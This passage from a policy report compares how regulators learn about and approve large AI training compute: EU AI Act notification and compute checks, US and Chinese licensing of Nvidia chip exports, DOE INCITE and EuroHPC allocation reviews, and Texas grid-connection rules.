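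All five concern whether the figure is right. None requires the developer to justify using that much compute, so even with the fuller notice, the Commission would know as little about the developer's reasons as BIS would have.

### Checking the figures

A regulator can compare the results of the two formulas for training compute. Estimates made in good faith can differ by a factor of two, although the average gap was a factor of 1.4 in 23 cases that Erben and colleagues compared. Erben and colleagues would require both figures from every developer and treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance.

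That tolerance is generous. The invented developer would have to understate one of its two figures 31-fold to get below 10²⁵, and comparing the two would expose this. But a developer planning a run of 5 × 10²⁵ could report a little under a fifth of the true figure by one method, which would put it below 10²⁵, and stay within the tolerance.

Near the threshold, the choice of method can determine whether an honest provider must notify. Suppose the two formulas give 0.72 × 10²⁵ and 1.44 × 10²⁵. The main text of the study combines estimates with the geometric mean, which gives 1.02 × 10²⁵ and requires a notice. Its annex uses the harmonic mean, which gives 0.96 × 10²⁵ and does not require one. The Commission's guidelines avoid the need to combine estimates by letting providers use a single method of their choice. But a provider could then report only the lower figure, as long as it honestly judged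 that figure accurate to within 30%. For the invented reservation, that margin allows for an actual utilisation between 28% and 52%.

Erben and colleagues preferred the hardware-based method of the two for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about the model. Most of the gain in secrecy is lost if the regulator also requires the other estimate, or asks for the architecture and dataset size, as Erben and colleagues suggest in the third item of their list. The Commission's minimal notice protects secrets better, but leaves the Commission with nothing to compare the hardware figure with unless it asks for more information.

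Hardware records also have practical limits. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, something fails about every 30 minutes, or roughly 4,300 times over the hypothetical run. Erben and colleagues therefore advised regulators to accept averages instead of logs for every chip.

The Commission could also check a provider's figures against energy use. The Act requires providers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption, from which the Commission could infer how many hours the chips ran. But the provider supplies these numbers too, so a company that falsified all its figures consistently could pass every comparison. Only a regulator or trusted third party with access to the hardware could determine whether the figures were true.

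Cloud providers already keep data on chips and running times for billing, and these records are evidence that does not come from the developer. For the invented developer, they could show 100,000 connected chips in use for 90 days. At full speed, those chips would produce 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is the upper limit for any estimate. The records are weaker evidence if the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, or if the developer divides the work among several clouds. Erben and colleagues also noted that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe and that the Commission's authority to obtain such data is unclear. They suggested a voluntary arrangement in which developers ask their cloud providers for records as proof of compliance.

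All these checks require the Commission to know about a training run. To find undeclared runs, it could keep a map of large clusters and their owners, have cloud companies identify their biggest customers, or look for models that perform too well for the compute their makers reported. It could also rely on employees to report them, since the Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches.

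### Arguing that a model poses no systemic risk

When it gives notice, a provider may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. This is the closest the procedure comes to a justification, but the argument concerns the model and does not affect whether the developer may use the compute. The provider bears the burden of proof and must present evidence of the model's capabilities. Before training, that evidence consists of forecasts, such as benchmark scores extrapolated from smaller models. The European Commission also strongly advises the provider to supply the architecture, the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the training techniques. A provider that contests the classification may therefore have to disclose much more than one that accepts it.

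The Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so the invented developer would have little chance at 31 times the threshold of 10²⁵. Promising safeguards would not succeed either, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risk, which the provider must manage. Before rejecting the provider's arguments, the Commission sends a draft decision and hears the provider, and its final decision must give reasons. While the Commission decides, the provider's duties apply and training can continue. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the provider must notify again when the facts change substantially.

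### Information requests and confidentiality

Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from a provider. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission could use this power to obtain evidence missing from the provider's short notice. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92.

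Article 78 requires the Commission to keep what it learns confidential, including trade secrets and other business information. This duty is in some tension with Article 52, which requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk. Listing a model as soon as the Commission received an early notice would reveal the developer's next product. The Act makes the list subject to the protection of trade secrets, which probably allows the Commission to wait until the model is released, though no provision expressly permits this.

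### Enforcement since August 2026

The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission expected companies already training or planning a model above the threshold for the EU market to notify it within two weeks of that date. For the first year, the Commission could not punish companies that failed to do so. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

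Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider for failing to notify it of a model, and it can then classify the model without a notification. The fine can be up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A large developer would take that fine more seriously than the $10,000 in the US plan.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also evaluate models before release and restrict access to the EU market. This comes closer to a power of refusal, but it applies to the model, not to the reservation or the training run. A provider can also release a model without the Commission's consent unless the Commission intervenes. Still, a developer that fears losing the European market after using a large cluster for 90 days has a reason to talk to the Commission early, and the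 Commission encourages informal cooperation during training.

The AI Office sent its first information requests in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on the 29th according to Mondaq. Mondaq reported that requests about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release went to developers that the Commission did not name, while more than 30 companies received requests about copyright and missing summaries of their training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, but gave the subject as safety and security. The two accounts may group the requests differently. Neither describes questions about planned training runs or late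 notices, and a request does not in itself mean that a company broke the law.

It is unclear how many notices the Commission has received, or from whom, and its capacity to use them is limited. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigned for active enforcement, wanted regulators to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

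### A threshold under review

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the AI Omnibus, which mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks no change to Article 52.

The threshold itself is more likely to change. The Commission can alter it through a delegated act, without reopening the whole law. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) reports that France and Germany had pressed for a higher figure to spare their own companies. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing an internal note, reports that a review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers'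 outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that by April the Commission had not committed to a new figure, though tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ within months. A Commission information page describes the threshold as "currently under review".

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. They cited an estimate by Sastry and colleagues that a 10²⁵ FLOP run costs only about $7 million, and they wanted the regulator to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP ranged from 25 to 2,007 across three dates up to August 2026. Even 25 models would be a lot of work for 36 people.

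A higher threshold would also make evasion easier. At 10²⁶, the hypothetical developer would still have to notify if it trained one model, but not if it divided the cluster among four. The US plan guarded against this with a separate trigger for clusters, which the EU lacks. If the Commission raises the threshold, it will receive fewer notices about minor models, but it could also miss a reservation of 100,000 chips.

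## US and Chinese approval of large AI chip orders

Under the US reporting plan and the EU's AI Act, a developer tells the regulator what it intends to do and then goes ahead, but a developer that wants US-designed chips in another country may have to wait for permission. BIS, which drafted the reporting plan, can refuse to license the export, and China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), can refuse to let the chips into China. Both agencies often rule on the chips before the developer has settled what to train on them.

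### A quota for each country

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS announced its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), BIS's starting position on a licence application depended on the destination and on where the buyer and its ultimate parent were headquartered.

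| Tier | Countries | BIS's starting position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan | Approval, and most buyers from these countries could skip the licence |
| 2 | All countries not in the other two tiers | Approval until the country's quota ran out, then refusal |
| 3 | China, Macau, Russia, Iran and others, mostly under US arms embargoes | Denial |

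The quota was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP). To calculate TPP, BIS multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 16,000 in either format, because halving the bits doubles the speed. This avoids the uncertainty over number formats in the cluster trigger of the 2024 plan. The quota works out as:

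790,000,000 ÷ 16,000 ≈ 49,400 chips

Perkins Coie rounds this to 50,000. A government could double its country's quota by giving the United States certain assurances. A separate exception let each buyer outside Tier 3 import about 1,700 chips a year without a licence.

Under a national quota, the US could have refused a Tier 2 company with a harmless project and excellent security simply because other buyers in the country had ordered first.

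### What a vetted operator had to show

A company with many data centres could apply once to become a "validated end user" and then receive chips without a licence for each shipment. BIS had opened this route to data centres in 2024, and the framework divided it into universal and national status. Companies from Tier 1 could seek universal status, which covered sites in Tiers 1 and 2 and had no limit on the number of chips. National status was also open to companies from Tier 2, but it covered one country at a time and capped the number of chips for each company.

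BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* set out what an operator had to demonstrate:

- a credible plan or track record on data centre security, US export law and human rights;
- no ties to foreign military or intelligence users that BIS restricts;
- no dependence on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies or others in Tier 3;
- security that met a demanding US government standard, with an outside assessor certifying this every year.

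The operator also had to disclose joint ventures with Tier 3 companies and nearly all ownership stakes those companies held in it. Server areas could not have windows, and each site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

Every 1 February and 1 August, the operator would have had to report how many chips of each type it had bought, moved and installed at each site, and how many it had lost or scrapped. A universal operator would have had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries and 180 days' before exports to a new site. BIS could have audited records and buildings and withdrawn the operator's status. It would have published the address of every site where a universal operator could receive chips, which a company might well have wanted to keep from its competitors.

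The approval came with limits on where operators could place their capacity. A universal operator could place no more than 25% of its computing power in Tier 2 countries and no more than 7% in any one of them. An American one also had to keep at least half in the United States. These limits resemble an allocation rule, except that they divide capacity by location instead of by use.

One paragraph of the guidelines applied to training itself. An operator needed BIS's authorisation to train a closed model with more than 10²⁶ operations outside the Tier 1 countries, or to rent out capacity for such training to a company from outside those countries. This came close to requiring approval for a training run. But the same run in Texas would not have needed BIS's authorisation, so BIS was evidently concerned with who might obtain the model rather than what the model might do.

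### What BIS rescinded, kept and added

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the framework. That month BIS, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it would not enforce the framework. The text stayed in the regulations for another year and a half, and the guidelines for vetted operators were still there in late August 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that companies were unsure in the meantime which parts remained valid.

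BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, formally rescinded the framework and confirmed that BIS had never enforced it. It removed the worldwide licence requirement, the country tiers and quotas, the authorisations for vetted operators and the controls on model weights. BIS kept an exception for chips being manufactured and the worldwide reach of an older rule that brings many foreign-made chips under US control because their makers use US technology.

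The November rule added two licence requirements. The first covers chips for any data centre worldwide that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this threshold at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media are exempt.

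The second covers advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if someone files reports. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that exports to about 40 countries already required a licence. Elsewhere, a supplier needs one only if the buyer or the data centre's customers come from a restricted country.

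### The invented cluster in Malaysia

The hypothetical developer's 100,000 H100-class chips total 1.6 billion TPP, about twice the framework's basic quota for a Tier 2 country such as Malaysia. If the developer wanted to install the chips there, approval would depend mainly on its nationality.

| Developer's headquarters | January 2025 framework, had BIS enforced it | Rules since 19 November 2026 |
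|---|---|---|
| United States | Allowed for a vetted operator, if the chips were at most 7% of its computing power | No licence, but monthly reports |
| Malaysia | Too large for the basic quota | Licence needed |
| China | Presumption of denial | Licence needed to buy the chips, or for a data centre to rent it more than about 750 |

To stay within the 7% limit, the American developer would have needed about 1.43 million such chips in total (100,000 ÷ 0.07). To take delivery in September, it would have had to notify BIS of the new site by early March. It would also have needed BIS's authorisation for the training run if the model was closed, because the run would pass 10²⁶ FLOP.

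Under the present rules, the same developer needs no permission. Lawyers disagree about who files the monthly reports. Morrison Foerster assigns them to the exporter, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) assigns them to the recipient. Either way, BIS learns of the chips, whereas no federal reporting duty would apply to an identical cluster in Texas. The Malaysian government may soon receive similar information. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

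### US licences for the H200

Nvidia's H200 has about the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory. It was at least two generations behind Nvidia's best chips by August 2026. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, with the US government taking 25% of each sale.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. For the H200 and weaker chips, BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The exporter has to supply nine certifications, which cover these subjects:

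| Subject | What the exporter must certify or provide |
|---|---|
| US supply | Sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers |
| Quantity | Total exports of the product to China and Macau stay within 50% of what US customers have received |
| End use | No military, intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons use |
| Remote users | A list of intended cloud customers from China and seven other places, and the buyer's procedures for screening customers |
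| Trained models | A buyer that rents out the chips will not pass model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS's consent |
| Site security | A description of the buyer's physical security |
| Testing | An independent US laboratory checks every shipment, usually by sampling |

BIS expected about 100 extra applications a year and estimated that they would take 28.3 hours in total. That is about 17 minutes each, which is hard to believe for an application with so many parts.

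The seller normally applies for the export license, so much of what BIS learns about a developer comes through Nvidia or a distributor. A Chinese cloud company must give its American supplier a list of its customers, which is commercially sensitive even if BIS protects it well.

The testing requirement also helps the US government collect revenue. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that direct exports from abroad to China still face a presumption of denial. Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips through the United States, where a 25% import duty applies. The same presumption still applies to Chinese companies' sites in third countries, so on paper a Chinese developer had a better chance of obtaining H200s for Beijing than for a subsidiary in Malaysia.

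### China's purchase approvals

The US conditions are in the Federal Register. Press accounts of the Chinese procedure rest largely on unnamed people and cite no published rule.

In January 2026 Chinese officials told Alibaba and other large technology companies that they could prepare H200 orders, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*. The companies still needed permission to import the chips. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that the NDRC must approve each purchase separately. A company reportedly has to explain why it needs foreign chips and why domestic ones would not do.

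Chinese officials want to keep the home market for Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, but this conflicts with their aim of helping Chinese AI companies keep up with American ones. Goel reports in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* that Chinese AI companies increasingly run finished models on domestic chips but that most still train on Nvidia's. DeepSeek, for example, failed to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

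If the NDRC applies the reported test, a company's best argument for importing chips is that it wants to train a leading model, which is the use a regulator worried about dangerous models would examine most closely.

Regulators also reportedly told companies that they could send H200s to Hong Kong, which lies outside the mainland's customs border, and use them there. Tom's Hardware calculated that 100,000 of the chips need about 125 megawatts, while all 47 data centres in Hong Kong have a total of about 581 megawatts. A single company's order would take more than a fifth of that capacity, and the cluster of data centres meant to relieve the shortage is not due until 2029. The permission was therefore of little use for most of the chips.

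### What reached the buyers

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 January 2026 | BIS begins case-by-case review |
| 25 February | Nvidia says that it has a US licence for small amounts but no sales |
| May | About ten Chinese companies hold US approval |
| 14 July | Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, tells Congress of "minimal exports" |
| August | ByteDance and Tencent have about 10,000 chips each |
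| November | About 600,000 chips wait in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission |
| 17 November | Nvidia says that it has stopped shipping |

Kessler's testimony appears in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The August figures come from the Financial Times, which cited two people with knowledge of the matter. Reuters could not immediately confirm them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia H200 chips reach China in small shipments, FT reports* (2026), but in November Reuters reported similar quantities from its own sources. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that this figure covers all Hopper chips, not just the H200.

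Nvidia gave no reason for stopping the shipments. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that China had already largely refused delivery, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That explains the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong better than a shortage of American licences does.

Washington cleared each company to buy up to 100,000 H200s, the same number as in the hypothetical reservation. With the full allowance and 40% utilisation, ByteDance could have trained a model of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. With 10,000 chips, it can reach only 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time and would need about 289 days to pass 10²⁶. The NDRC therefore limited what ByteDance could train on H200s in China far more than BIS did, although it was reportedly trying to protect Chinese chipmakers, not slow AI.

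Nvidia had built most of this stock for Chinese customers before it knew whether Beijing would admit the chips, so much of the risk of a late refusal fell on Nvidia rather than the developers.

### The reasons each government demands

BIS asks who will use the chips, whether anyone could divert them and whether American customers will face shortages. The NDRC reportedly asks whether a Chinese product would work instead. A company could satisfy both agencies without describing the model it plans to train. Neither agency asks for the model's expected capabilities, the developer's safety tests or a plan for responding if training produces a dangerous model.

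In the November rule, BIS warned that advanced models could help people develop weapons of mass destruction and carry out cyberattacks. It responds to these risks by keeping computing power from certain countries, because it assumes the danger depends on who controls a model. This approach easily clears an American developer with poor safety practices but may block a careful Chinese one. The US restrictions on model releases in June 2026 were a separate measure.

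The H200 licences show that a government can attach detailed conditions to a chip order, including conditions on what happens to models trained on the chips. BIS could in principle add a safety condition to these licences. It would then need staff who can judge a developer's answers, and the foreign developer would have to trust a US agency with its plans. BIS also could not apply such a condition to chips bought for use in the United States, where most American developers build, because domestic purchases need no export licence.

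### Delay and unpublished criteria

The first substantial deliveries came about seven months after the January rule, and both governments contributed to the delay. The US had licensed only small amounts by late February. It had approved about ten buyers by May, but the chips still needed approval from China's NDRC.

A developer that books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead would have had to guess both US and Chinese policy over that period. BIS announced a worldwide system in January 2025, dropped it within four months and took until November 2026 to delete it. In China, an approval reported in January 2026 covered more than 400,000 chips for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, but the August deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent together came to about 5% of that number.

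The American approval process was not fully transparent, even though its rules were published. The January rule does not contain the limit of 100,000 chips per customer, so that figure presumably comes from the terms of individual licences, which buyers learn about one at a time. Because review is "case-by-case", an applicant that meets every condition still has no assurance of a licence.

The many conditions did not guarantee careful checks either. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* describes a New York Times investigation of New Matrix, an approved buyer whose listed building near Beijing was empty. Corporate records tied its owners to a private equity firm that the United States had placed on a restricted list. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler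 had pressed staff to speed up approvals. If both accounts are right, pressure for quick decisions may have weakened the checks on end users that justified the licences.

### Rented capacity abroad

An export licence covers the movement of a chip, but a developer can use a chip remotely from another continent. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. It did not say whether the rule also covered renting out time on the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of AI chips and had data centres that served customers in China.

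It is debatable whether this was evasion. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule always covered such rentals, a position that Morrison Foerster calls contestable. WilmerHale also notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because BIS thought it needed the bill. A court might therefore side with a data centre that challenged the November rule.

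BIS set the threshold in that rule very low. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100-class chips would need more than a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for a single model. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the licence by spreading a customer's work over several connected sites. The rule also applies if an operator takes on such customers after the chips arrive, so it covers later changes in use better than a one-time notification of a purchase would.

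Enforcement relies heavily on private companies. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers' ownership and, if the data centre will not give enough information, must resolve the matter before shipping. If BIS itself could approve a buyer with an empty office, a supplier or operator may well miss a hidden owner.

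The investment bank Jefferies forecast the rule might cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, although Nvidia said other customers would take up the supply. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. BIS will review their applications case by case and has set no quota.

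## How public supercomputers and power grids judge requests for capacity

BIS and China's NDRC can both refuse a chip order, but neither is known to check whether the buyer needs all the chips it wants. Electricity regulators and public supercomputer committees routinely ask about need. The committees decide how many hours to approve for each research project, but only on their own machines, so an applicant they turn down may run the same computation elsewhere. The regulators decide what a data centre must show before a utility builds power lines for it, and they mostly require notification and set financial conditions.

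### What an INCITE applicant submits

The US Department of Energy (DOE) lets outside researchers use two of the world's fastest supercomputers, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory. Its INCITE programme allocates up to 60% of the machines' time. Another DOE programme allocates 30%, and the directors of the two centres keep 10% for their own priorities. Companies can apply to INCITE, as can researchers from outside the United States.

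Applicants request time in node-hours. A node is one of the connected computers that make up the machine, and each of Frontier's 9,856 nodes has four AMD accelerator chips. According to INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors*, an applicant describes the project in up to 15 pages and adds a table of milestones. The table lists each milestone's node-hours, storage, software and planned dates, so a reviewer can trace every block of hours to a result. Applicants who want more than two million node-hours on either machine must be especially explicit about why they need them. Very small requests may also fail, because INCITE reserves its time for work that requires a machine of this size.

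The applicant also has to show that the software can use the machine efficiently. There are two standard tests. In a strong scaling test, the team runs the same problem on more and more nodes and records how much faster it finishes. Suppose a program takes 100 minutes on 100 nodes and 60 minutes on 200. Perfect scaling would have cut the time to 50 minutes, so:

efficiency = ideal time ÷ measured time = 50 ÷ 60 ≈ 83%

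The larger run finishes sooner but uses 20% more node-hours (200 instead of 167). In a weak scaling test, the team enlarges the problem along with the number of nodes and checks whether the running time stays the same.

INCITE wants these measurements from the code the team will use, including the time it spends reading and writing data. A team without access to a suitable machine can ask one of the centres for a small startup allocation to run the tests. *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar* (Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, 2026) advised applicants to adapt their software to the machine before applying, and to have their main staff already committed rather than still to be hired. Proposals were due on 15 June 2026 for awards starting on 1 February 2027, so a team needed its scaling evidence more than seven months before its first production run.

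### Two reviews and a committee

Scientific panels and computing specialists review each proposal separately. For the 2026 awards, 109 scientists sat on the panels. Under the rules in INCITE (2024), one primary and two secondary reviewers read each proposal before the panel discusses it. At least one specialist from each centre then judges whether the software is ready. A poor technical assessment can reduce a promising project to a small preliminary allocation, though a good one is not enough to win an award.

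A committee of centre directors and senior managers makes the selection, which DOE must approve. Applicants can appeal clerical or procedural errors but not the panel's opinion of the science.

The applicant must also show that the work cannot be done anywhere else. Many commercial AI developers would struggle to meet this condition because they can rent comparable chips from a cloud company. China reportedly applies a similar test to H200 purchases.

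Berrill and colleagues gave these totals for 2026:

| Machine | Node-hours requested | Node-hours awarded | Share awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 82 million | 37 million | 45% |
| Aurora | 53 million | 29.3 million | 55% |
| Polaris | 6.9 million | 2.45 million | 36% |

Polaris is a smaller Argonne machine that INCITE no longer offers. A node-hour provides a different amount of computation on each machine, so only the percentages are comparable.

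INCITE received 142 proposals by this count, or 143 according to the awards announcement by OLCF (2026), the Oak Ridge centre. It made 75 awards, accepting 19 of the 20 proposals to renew existing projects and 56 of the 122 new proposals. Reviewers rated 88% of all proposals, about 125, as meritorious, so at least 50 projects received no time although reviewers thought they deserved it. A refusal from INCITE usually means that other projects ranked higher, so it is weak evidence that the work was not worth doing.

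Cuts to successful projects also contribute to the gap between requests and awards. When a machine is oversubscribed, the committee works out how much time each top-ranked team needs to achieve something significant, and may grant time for only part of the plan. Berrill and colleagues told applicants to connect each planned run to a milestone so that the milestone table shows what the project would lose from a cut.

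### Taking back unused time

A team can pass both reviews and still leave its hours unused. The centres check on 1 May and 1 September and can take back part of what remains, according to ALCF's *Pullback Policy*, which covers Argonne:

| Date | Share of the award used so far | Most the centre can take from the unused balance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | Under 10% | 30% |
| 1 May | 10% to 15% | 15% |
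| 1 September | Under 10% | 75% |
| 1 September | 10% to 33% | 50% |
| 1 September | 33% to 50% | 33% |

Oak Ridge has the same schedule. In its example, a project with one million hours that has used only 50,000 by 1 May loses 30% of the remaining 950,000, or 285,000 hours. Argonne discusses each case with the project's leader before deciding. DOE's other large programme is stricter. On 1 March 2027, eight months into its allocation year, it will take half the unused balance from any project that has used less than a quarter of its time, according to ASCR's *Allocation Reduction Information*. Projects can ask for an exemption.

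These rules respond to projects' slow use of their allocated time. NERSC (2024), another DOE centre, told its users that near the end of the first quarter of 2024, more than half its projects had used under 8% of their time, and more than 20% had used none. Steady use would have brought them close to 25%. Some teams may have planned to start later, so the figures don't prove that they had asked for too much, but they do suggest that even researchers with a detailed plan are poor at predicting when they will compute.

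Project leaders at Oak Ridge must also report every quarter. If a report is a month late, OLCF stops accepting the project's jobs, and after three months it locks every project member out of its machines. OLCF can do this without going to court or imposing a fine because it runs the machines. BIS would have had no such control over a developer that ignored its quarterly questions.

### Proprietary work

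INCITE accepts proprietary projects, whose results a company wants to keep private, but the company pays the full cost of the machine time. These projects go through the same peer review and have the same progress reporting requirements as others. In the 2026 round, the drug company Qubit Pharmaceuticals received 1.3 million node-hours on Aurora, and the fusion company Type One Energy received 1.1 million on Frontier. It is unclear from the award announcement whether either project was proprietary, and using proprietary software does not by itself make a project proprietary.

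Proprietary information is harder to protect in a proposal than in the results. INCITE tells applicants to leave it out of their proposals. An applicant who thinks reviewers need it must contact the programme's manager at least a month before the deadline to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and must accept that the reviewers will see it. Reviewers sign a standard agreement, but not with the applicant, because that would reveal their identities. They can come from industry and abroad, and INCITE excludes anyone with a conflict of interest from the discussion.

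This is tolerable for a turbine manufacturer that can describe its problem without revealing its designs. A leading AI developer would have more to lose, because the number of chips, the planned architecture and the scaling results are nearly all of what it wants to keep secret, and many of the people best able to judge them work for its competitors.

### EuroHPC and AI companies

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) is an EU body that buys supercomputers with national governments and allocates part of their time. It reviews larger requests more closely. A team can get a small benchmark allocation within about two weeks and use its scaling results in a later proposal. For a year of large-scale use under Regular Access, EuroHPC JU (2025) allows up to four months for evaluation. A committee of scientists and engineers ranks the proposals, and EuroHPC JU's Governing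 Board approves the selection. The largest requests take about six months, and applicants must justify their need for an extremely large allocation and show that they can use it, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU Extreme Scale Access call*.

AI companies have quicker routes. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) sets aside up to 30% of EuroHPC JU's share of machine time for them, and small companies and startups pay nothing. LUMI's *Access calls for AI Factories*, from the Finnish site of one of the machines, gives the size limit and the waiting times:

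| Mode | Intended for | How applications are decided |
|---|---|---|
| Playground | Beginners with small needs | In order of arrival, with access within two working days |
| Fast Lane | Experienced users who need up to 50,000 GPU hours | In order of arrival, with approval within four working days |
| Large Scale | Anyone who needs more than that | By a panel of experts, after one of two monthly deadlines |

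A GPU hour is one hour on one accelerator chip. On H100-class chips at 40% utilisation, the Fast Lane limit amounts to:

50,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 7.2 × 10²² FLOP

That is less than 1% of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, so a quick decision carries little risk of missing a model near that threshold. The hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips would use up the limit in half an hour and supply 216 million chip-hours over 90 days. INCITE's 2026 awards on Frontier total about 148 million chip-hours (37 million node-hours, with four chips per node), and those chips are slower than H100s for AI training. Public reviewers have therefore never had to judge a request as large as those leading AI developers now make.

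Winners of certain EU innovation awards skip EuroHPC's evaluation and go to the front of the queue. In an earlier call for AI projects, EuroHPC JU (2024) scored each proposal from 0 to 5 on three criteria and required at least 3 on each and 10 in total. Proposals that passed received computing time in order of arrival until it ran out. A mediocre early proposal could therefore receive time ahead of an excellent later one, which is less likely under INCITE's ranking.

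In its first five years, EuroHPC JU (2025) awarded more than 145 million node-hours to some 2,334 projects, an average of about 62,000 each. This total covers only successful applications, so it does not show how far requests exceeded supply.

### What the reviewers leave out

INCITE's reviewer questionnaire (2026) covers the importance of the problem, the method, the team and the estimate of computing time. For industry proposals, reviewers can also count the economic or strategic benefit to the business. None of the questions covers harm that the results might cause.

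In 2026 a University of Chicago team received 550,000 node-hours on Aurora, and additional node-hours on Polaris, for work on a model that designs proteins from written prompts. Such a model could be very useful in medicine, but people who worry about biological weapons would want to know how the team will control access to it. DOE could ask about this before it approves the list of awards, but INCITE's rules set no criteria for that approval.

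The centres do set some limits. OLCF bans work on the design or development of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons and can withdraw access from a user who poses a security or safety risk. But it makes each project's leader responsible for knowing whether the work generates prohibited data. The ban excludes openly declared weapons research, but it does not require anyone to estimate what a general-purpose model will be able to do after training.

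### Speculative requests for electricity in Texas

Electricity regulators, by contrast, have to deal with duplicate requests. A company that wants to build one data centre can ask several utilities for power and build wherever it gets a connection first. If requests cost little, the utilities together plan for far more demand than will appear. A utility that builds lines and substations for a customer that never connects may have to recover the cost from its other customers.

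Texas Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, addresses this for sites that need 75 megawatts or more. It directs the state's Public Utility Commission to write connection standards, under which a customer has to:

- disclose any similar request in Texas that would lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one if approved;
- show that it owns or leases the site, or has some other legal right to it;
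- pay at least $100,000 for the first study of the connection;
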